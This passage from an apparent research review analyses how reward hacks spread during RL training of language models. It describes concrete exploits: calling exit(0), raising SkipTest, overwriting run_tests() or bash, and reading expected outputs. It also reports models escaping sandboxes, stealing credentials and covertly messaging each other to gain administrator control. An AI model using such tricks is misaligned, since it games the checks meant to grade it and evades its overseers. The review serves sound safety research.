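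Trainers cannot expect better results just from switching to the token-level loss. *Balanced Aggregation* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compared it with the original loss on two models and two sets of maths problems. Peak accuracy differed by less than 1.5 percentage points in every comparison, and neither loss was consistently better. The token-level loss has its own bias, because it weights the rewarded outputs by their average length and the rejected ones by theirs. If the rewarded outputs are short, the update mainly pushes the policy away from its failures.

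Their alternative averages over all the tokens in the rewarded outputs and, separately, over all those in the rejected outputs, then weights each average by the number of outputs in it. In the example above, each token of the exploit gets about 4 per cent of the weight it has in original GRPO, because the 500-token solution shares the average. The two methods treat the exploit identically if it is the only rewarded output in its group, which is usually the case on hard prompts, where exploits took hold in the experiments with real judges.

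Lyu and colleagues used DAPO's token-level loss, so short exploits in their runs got no extra weight per token. Under original GRPO, two exploits with equal exposure but different lengths get different updates, so exposure might need a correction for length in those runs.

### Length limits and penalties

Trainers cap the length of an output, and an honest attempt that reaches the cap before giving an answer normally earns nothing. A short exploit never reaches the cap, which was 1,536 tokens for Lyu and colleagues and 20,480 in *DAPO*.

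The cap therefore lowers the pass rate that an exploit has to beat. If a policy would solve half of its problems without the cap, but two fifths of those solutions exceed it, the pass rate drops from 50 to 30 per cent. An exploit that the verifier accepts on 40 per cent of prompts is then above the sharing threshold instead of below it, so sharing helps it spread.

*DAPO* shows that the handling of truncated outputs can greatly affect honest learning. Its trainer gives them a negative reward by default, which can penalize sound reasoning for being long. Leaving them out of the loss raised the score of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on AIME 2024 from 30 to 36. The paper did not study exploits, but anything that helps honest attempts earn reward should reduce the advantage of a short exploit.

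Some trainers add a penalty that grows with length. In *DAPO*, it starts at 16,384 tokens and rises linearly to a full point at 20,480, so an output of 18,432 tokens loses half a point. Liu, Yin and colleagues use a milder version that applies only to the last 512 or 4,096 tokens before the maximum length, where it reaches at most 0.3. Neither penalty separates a 10-token exploit from a 500-token solution, because both are far too short to be penalized.

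A per-token penalty would give a short exploit a higher reward than a longer correct solution, and GRPO's normalization would exaggerate the difference. Suppose the trainer subtracts 0.0002 per token, and a group contains seven correct 500-token solutions and one accepted 10-token exploit. The solutions earn 0.9 and the exploit 0.998. Without the penalty, all eight rewards would be equal and the group would have no effect on the policy. With the penalty, the exploit gets an advantage of 2.47, the same as if it alone had passed. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, almost any penalty would give this result, even a very small one. Under Dr. GRPO, which skips that division, the advantage would be only 0.086.

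Agent tasks, in which a model takes a series of actions such as running commands and editing files, usually limit the number of actions or the running time. These limits should act like a cap on tokens. A limit of 30 actions would rule out an honest solution that takes 40 actions but still allow a shortcut that takes five. Even without a limit, if each action has a 98 per cent chance of going right, the honest solution succeeds about 45 per cent of the time and the shortcut about 90 per cent.

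### Experiments in which length varied

In an appendix to their arithmetic experiments, Egashira and colleagues tested a verifier that accepts any output whose length falls within a chosen interval, whatever the answer. This is a universal exploit, since an output of the right length earns reward on every problem. In most settings, however, the policy exploited it only weakly. The verifier accepted fewer than 30 per cent of wrong answers throughout training, and the policy still learned, though more slowly than with a correct verifier.

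Wider intervals were easier to hit, and the share of wrong answers accepted rose to about half. Intervals near 300 tokens also did more harm than others, because the policy's outputs average about 300 tokens when it is trained with a correct verifier, so ordinary attempts already earned the undeserved reward. Exploitation was probably weak elsewhere because length depends on hundreds of separate token choices, and no single token puts an output inside the interval. These runs test how easily a policy learns to control its length, so they don't directly show whether short exploits are learned sooner than long ones.

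An exploit that shortens outputs speeds up training once it takes over. In the main runs by Lyu and colleagues, which all had 300 steps, a run took 2.7 hours when an exploit took over and shortened the outputs, and 5.5 to 7 hours otherwise. These times correspond to about 110 steps per hour with the exploit and 45 to 55 without it. A developer who trains for a fixed number of hours would therefore give a policy with a short exploit about twice as many steps. The speed-up comes after the takeover, so it cannot explain why the exploit appeared early.

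Exploitation can also slow training. Some of Egashira and colleagues' trigram runs hit their time limit, the shortest at step 186 of 300, partly because collapsing policies produced long outputs. The verifier required a phrase such as "reason step by" only once, but the reward had no token penalty to discourage the policy from repeating it.

No published study appears to have measured the effect of an exploit's length while holding its propensity and acceptance rate fixed. Lyu and colleagues came closest, because planting the strings largely separated propensity from length. But the strings also differed in acceptance rate, and the nine times an exploit took hold in their core runs involved only four of the 14 kinds. The two runs that paired "{" with the longer "Thought process:" don't isolate the effect of length either, because propensity and acceptance rate are enough to explain their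 results.

A difference in how quickly reinforcement learning picks up universal and instance-specific exploits could come partly from their length. The universal exploits that took over against real judges were often a symbol, a stock phrase or an empty response, whereas the wrong programs that passed Zhang's leaky tests were ordinary attempts at the task. Li and colleagues' multiplication task avoids this problem because both kinds of exploit were two-digit strings.

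## Reports from coding runs where one loophole was open on every task

Coding environments usually run the model's program alongside the tests that grade it, so a few lines of code can sometimes produce a pass without solving the task. If the same lines work on every task, they are a universal exploit. OpenAI and Anthropic have described such cases from their own training, and smaller groups have produced them in open models. These cases are closer to practice than experiments with planted keywords. But none of the experimenters set out to compare universal exploits with instance-specific ones, so the evidence on which kind is learned faster is indirect.

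### Exiting early and skipping the tests

OpenAI trained a reasoning model from the same family as o1 and o3-mini on tasks where it had to add functionality to code until all the unit tests passed. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga et al., 2025) describes two hacks that the model found during this run.

The command exit(0) ends a program and signals that it finished without errors. Because of a bug, the model could call it before all the tests had run and still earn the reward. In one transcript, the model wrote that a complete solution would be hard to write and that exiting was unnatural but might pass the tests. It then called exit(0) and got a high reward.

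The other hack used SkipTest, an exception that makes Python's testing tools skip a test. The model raised it in functions outside the testing code, so the environment skipped tests that the model's code would otherwise have had to pass.

Neither hack depends on the particular task. Baker and colleagues report that once hacks this general appear, training quickly reinforces them until they affect nearly every environment. After the team noticed each hack and patched the bugs behind it, the hacking rate fell quickly. Shared weights may have helped remove the hacks as well as spread them, because a patched universal exploit fails on every task at once.

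In OpenAI's run, the exit hack appeared first and the SkipTest hack later. Similarly, in the patched-judge runs by Lyu and colleagues, another exploit soon replaced the blocked one. But OpenAI's SkipTest hack may have been growing before the patch. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reports a similar problem at the Qwen Team, whose agents tried other commands to get around a block on certain GitHub actions.

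During the same run, OpenAI's model also found hacks that worked on only some problems:

- It wrote placeholder functions where the tests covered little of the task.
- It altered libraries that the tests of some problems relied on.
- It decompiled a reference solution that someone had left in the environment by mistake.
- It replaced the pandas library with a local imitation.
- It read the expected values out of the test files while the program was running.

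Baker and colleagues often traced smaller spikes in hacking to such problem-specific strategies. The spikes are small partly because a hack that works on 1 per cent of the tasks can't exceed 1 per cent of all outputs, even if the model uses it every time it can. Their size alone therefore doesn't show how quickly the model learned the hacks. Comparing speed would require the hacking rate on just the tasks where each hack works. The list also mixes the two kinds of exploit, since reading expected values from a test file would work on any task where the model can open the file.

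In a separate experiment, Baker and colleagues trained a less advanced model that could edit the tests, although the prompt told it not to. They counted an output as cheating if it passed the edited tests but failed at least one of the original tests. The rate of cheating rose steadily during training. The model could also have hardcoded the expected answers, but inspection showed that editing the tests was the exploit it learned most easily. Both methods work on nearly every task, so the model probably learned to edit the tests first because that was easier to carry out.

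### Rewriting the test function

Smaller experiments have isolated one such loophole. The grader calls a function named run_tests(), and if the model's code defines a function with the same name, it replaces the original. The model can then pass every problem by defining a run_tests() that checks nothing.

*Steering RL Training* (2025) built this loophole into 992 LeetCode programming problems of medium and hard difficulty. It trained Qwen3-4B on them with GRPO for 200 steps, with 16 outputs per problem and 256 per step. The prompt named the function but did not mention that the model could replace it.

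Before training, the model hacked or tried to hack in 0.09 per cent of its outputs, or about once every four steps at this batch size. In every run, hacks outnumbered correct answers within about 80 to 100 steps. On test problems, the trained model hacked 79 per cent of the time. Another 14 per cent of the time, it solved the problem correctly but also replaced the test function.

The test problems used function names drawn at random from a list of ten, such as evaluate_function, so the model had learned to replace whatever function the prompt gave as the grader, rather than just one memorized name. Some of its replacements returned immediately, some printed the test values without checking them, and some contained wrong tests that agreed with the model's wrong answers.

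The takeover came much sooner than the results with LLM judges would suggest. If every early attempt had worked, initial exposure would have been about 0.23 rewarded hacks per step, and the line that Lyu and colleagues fitted would predict an onset near step 1,300. Group size explains little of the difference, since a lone rewarded output has an advantage of 3.75 in a group of 16 and 2.47 in a group of eight, a ratio of only 1.5. The model, learning rate and task also differed, so the fitted line may rank exploits within one set-up but does not reliably predict when onset will occur in another.

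Training on related behaviour can sustain a hack even when the hack itself is excluded. When the experimenters used a perfect detector to exclude every successful hack from the updates, the hacking rate still rose to 0.9 per cent. Correct answers that also replaced the test function stayed in the updates, and that behaviour continued to grow more common. When the experimenters penalized the hacks instead, the hacking rate stayed near zero.

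The other attempt used a detector that was wrong 10 per cent of the time, and the hack spread in one run. A wrong answer earned 0.5 for correct formatting. A hack earned 0.5 when the detector caught it and 3.5 when it did not, an average of 0.8, which was still more than a wrong answer earned. Under the sharing threshold, hacking would break even at an honest pass rate of 10 per cent. The untrained model solved about 20 per cent of the training problems, so hacking should initially have lost ground on average. But around step 50, the detector missed a few hacks, which briefly raised the average reward for hacking above that of all outputs. By about step 100, hacks made up a fifth of the batch. An exploit below the threshold can apparently spread if chance favours it early in training.

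### Early failure, retreat and rebound

In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) used the same loophole with Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, two small models released before RLVR became a standard part of training. The problems were again medium and hard LeetCode tasks. A program earned 0.5 if it compiled and another 3 if it passed all the tests.

From the first step, both models tried to rewrite the test function, but for about ten steps they mostly failed because they wrote real tests that their own solutions could not pass. In one example, Phi-4-mini had to write a program that decides whether two strings are exactly one edit apart. Its test asserted that "abc" and "abdc" are not, although inserting a "d" turns the first into the second, so the program failed the test.

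From about step 10 to step 25, the models mostly attempted honest solutions but solved few of the problems. After that, they went back to rewriting the test function, replacing its assertions with statements that print a success message. These rewrites always pass, and they dominated the rest of training. The pattern appeared in both models across five random seeds.

| Experiment | Model | Rewrites at the start | Hacking takes over | Hacking rate on test problems after training |
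|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Steering RL Training* | Qwen3-4B | 0.09% of outputs, including attempts | Steps 80–100 | 79% |
| Wu and Tang | Phi-4-mini | Frequent, mostly unsuccessful | After about step 25 | 99.9% |
| Wu and Tang | Llama-3.2-3B | Frequent, mostly unsuccessful | After about step 25 | 78.9% |

Training with the loophole also left the models much less able to solve such problems. When they could not touch the tests, Phi-4-mini solved 1.2 per cent of the LeetCode test problems and Llama-3.2-3B solved 1.9 per cent. Copies trained without the loophole solved 15.2 and 6.8 per cent.

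Wu and Tang suggest that the honest attempts in the middle phase taught the models what a passing output looks like, which made their later hacks more effective. A simpler explanation follows from the growth equations if rewriting the tests with assertions and rewriting them with print statements are treated as two different exploits. The assertion version was common at the start but had a low acceptance rate, so training made it rarer. The print version was presumably rare but passed every time, so it could have grown unnoticed through the first 25 steps and then risen sharply. Counting the print-only rewrites during those steps would help decide between the two explanations.

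Wu and Tang also tested what brings the hacking back. When given easier problems, Phi-4-mini kept solving them honestly, while Llama-3.2-3B solved fewer and returned to hacking. Wu and Tang then capped how many correct answers could contribute to each update, at values from 50 down to 10. Tighter caps brought the hacking back sooner in both models. This is some of the best evidence that an exploit's onset depends on how much reward the alternatives earn, because the cap changed the reward for honest solutions but not the loophole.

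These experiments show that an exploit available on every problem can take over within 25 to 100 steps without any planted examples. They can't show how much of that speed came from the loophole being open on every problem, since they had no runs where it was open on only some. Even with the loophole open on every task, the exploit did not take over in most of the models in *Countdown-Code*.

### Telling the model about the hacks first

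Anthropic had the opposite difficulty in 2025 when it studied the effects of reward hacking in coding environments from its own production training. Claude reportedly had great trouble finding the hacks unaided, so Anthropic trained it on synthetic documents describing them before reinforcement learning. In another version, Anthropic described the hacks in the prompt.

The hacks did not depend on the particular problem and would have earned reward whenever the model used them, so their acceptance rate was high. But the model tried them so rarely that training had little to reinforce. The documents made the model more likely to try them, as planted strings did in the experiments by Lyu and colleagues. Anthropic's experiment therefore gives little evidence of how soon a model would discover such a hack on its own.

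Describing reward hacking to a model may be enough to change how likely it is to hack, even without examples to copy. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues trained models on documents that discuss Claude's tendency to hack but do not demonstrate it. Hacking increased or decreased depending on the documents. They present this work as preliminary. If the result holds up, ordinary text about reward hacking in pretraining data could also affect which exploits a model tries first, and two models facing the same loophole could differ for reasons unrelated to the verifier.

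Anthropic was mainly interested in what else the model learned. Rogero reports that learning to hack sharply increased other unwanted behaviour, including deception, disabling monitors and sabotaging safety research. At the UK AI Security Institute, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) studied the same question in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, training open models, including Olmo 3 and GPT-OSS, on competitive programming tasks with three hacks. The models learned these universal exploits consistently, but the wider misbehaviour appeared only in some runs.

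### Environments meant to prevent a single trick

If one memorized hack works everywhere, a model may learn that hack and nothing more general. To avoid this, researchers in 2026 trained two open models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b, on varied hackable coding environments that required more than a handful of different strategies. They gave the models no documents about hacking, but they arranged the environments in a curriculum to encourage exploration.

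Both models learned to hack. In one environment, the designers included many tests that the model could not overwrite or special-case, so that each hack would require thinking about the specific task. GPT-OSS instead found an exploit that worked on every task. It replaced bash, the program that runs commands, with a dummy that always reports success, so the tests always passed.

This result is the most suggestive evidence for the claim in these reports, because the designers had tried to make hacks depend on the task and training still found one that worked regardless of the task. But the comparison wasn't controlled. Replacing bash may also have been easier to find or more reliable than the task-specific hacks, and either advantage would help it spread no matter how many tasks it worked on.

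The other common hacks were also reusable procedures. In a synthetic environment, GPT-OSS most often overwrote the tests or their data, or read the expected outputs and returned them. Kimi most often hardcoded the expected outputs by hand. Kimi was less likely to hack at the start and never found a hack in one family of environments, although its training was also harder to tune.

In new environments, both models hacked more than before training, but unevenly. They often tried the first exploit they came up with and gave up if it failed. In a maze task, for example, they rarely searched for the file that computed the reward, which would have shown them how to game it. The researchers concluded that the models had learned a set of transferable tricks rather than a general drive to find loopholes.

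That result differs from EleutherAI's, where a varied set of exploits produced very little hacking. The two attempts used different models, curricula and environments, so variety alone does not explain why only one worked.

In 2026, Anthropic trained a large Opus-class model on 80 production environments that the company knew were hackable. The trained model pursued reward well beyond those environments. In simulated security exercises, it broke out of its sandbox, stole credentials and attacked outside systems to get an answer key. The checkpoint it was trained from never made such attacks. The trained model behaved normally when there was no clear grader to satisfy. Anthropic tentatively describes it as seeking reward on its current task.

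A tendency to satisfy the grader by any available means is about as universal as an exploit can be, because it is rewarded in every environment with a flaw the model can find, even if the required actions are otherwise unrelated. If a model can represent that tendency as a single behaviour, it would have an advantage over 80 unrelated tricks under the growth equations, since rewards from every environment would add up. But the same outcome could arise if the model first learned separate tricks and only later generalized from them. The claim depends on which developed first, and the final behaviour does not show the order.

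### A rewarded word that spread to other prompts

A rewarded habit can also spread to prompts where it isn't rewarded. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why its models increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures. To train a "Nerdy" personality that users could select, OpenAI had used a reward signal for playful language. That signal scored outputs with "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than outputs to the same problem without those words in 76.2 per cent of the datasets OpenAI audited.

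OpenAI applied this reward only when the prompt asked for the Nerdy personality. During training, creature mentions rose by nearly the same proportion with and without that prompt, but they remained far more common with it. Nerdy responses made up 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's output but 66.7 per cent of its "goblin" mentions, so these mentions were about 78 times as frequent per response in Nerdy responses as in others.

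The earlier sharing calculation gives nearly equal proportional growth on rewarded and unrewarded prompts when many prompts reward the same behaviour. With 1,000 rewarded prompts and a similarity of 0.1 between any two prompts, a rewarded prompt receives about 100.9 times the push it would supply alone, and an unrewarded prompt receives 100 times that push. For a rare word, equal pushes mean equal proportional growth, so the prompts that differ only in the personality instruction probably had similar gradients. Assuming other reward signals did not penalize an occasional "goblin", there was also little to reduce the habit.

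The goblin case is a limited model of RLVR because the reward was for style, so no verifier accepted a wrong answer as correct. OpenAI also describes how the habit could spread through supervised fine-tuning. Some of the models' outputs became training data that later models learned to imitate, and a search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples with "goblin" or "gremlin". This could amplify a habit between generations of models without any transfer inside reinforcement learning. The comparison with and without the Nerdy prompt during training is therefore stronger evidence for transfer than the growth in mentions between releases.

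Removing the habit took longer than identifying its cause. OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered creature words from the training data. But GPT-5.5 had begun training before OpenAI found the cause. It mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never had the Nerdy personality. OpenAI added an instruction to the model's prompt in Codex, its coding tool, to suppress these mentions.

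### Which hacks people notice

Developers can report only the hacks they find, and an exploit that works on every task is much easier to find. Baker and colleagues say that a person would probably see their two widespread hacks in even a small sample of outputs. Their researchers spotted the exit hack as soon as the automated monitor did. The monitor caught the SkipTest hack first, but they think the researchers would have found it soon after.

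If a hack appears in half of a model's outputs, someone who reads ten at random has a 99.9 per cent chance of seeing it. If a hack works on only one task in 1,000, and the model uses it every time that task comes up, the same reader has about a 1 per cent chance of seeing it and would need to read about 3,000 outputs for a 95 per cent chance. The narrow hack would therefore probably never appear in a report, even though training has reinforced it as fully as it can.

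This also distorts the apparent timing. If a team dates a hack from when the team first notices it, a universal exploit will seem to start earlier than a task-specific one, even if both began to rise at the same step. The reports from production training can therefore establish that universal exploits spread widely and quickly, but not that they spread sooner than specific ones. Testing that would require training the same model, with the same starting propensity, on loopholes that differ from task to task, and none of these teams did so.

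Even a widely used exploit can go unnoticed. Rogero reports that OpenAI's models exploited an internal software-management system for more than two months, first to pass messages to each other and later to gain administrator control. OpenAI learned of it only when the activity crashed the system in early July 2026. It revoked the models' access, patched the flaws and continued training, but within days the models had found another way to communicate through the same system. The models' outputs may have contained evidence throughout, but people can miss it if they aren't monitoring the part of the system where the hack occurs.

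Patching can further bias the record of known exploits. Baker and colleagues warn that if developers fix only the hacks they detect, training may gradually favour those they cannot detect, although the team had found no evidence of this. A universal exploit that survived this process would leave few visible traces. The published exploits, by contrast, are easy to recognize in the code, such as an early exit or a test function that only prints a success message.
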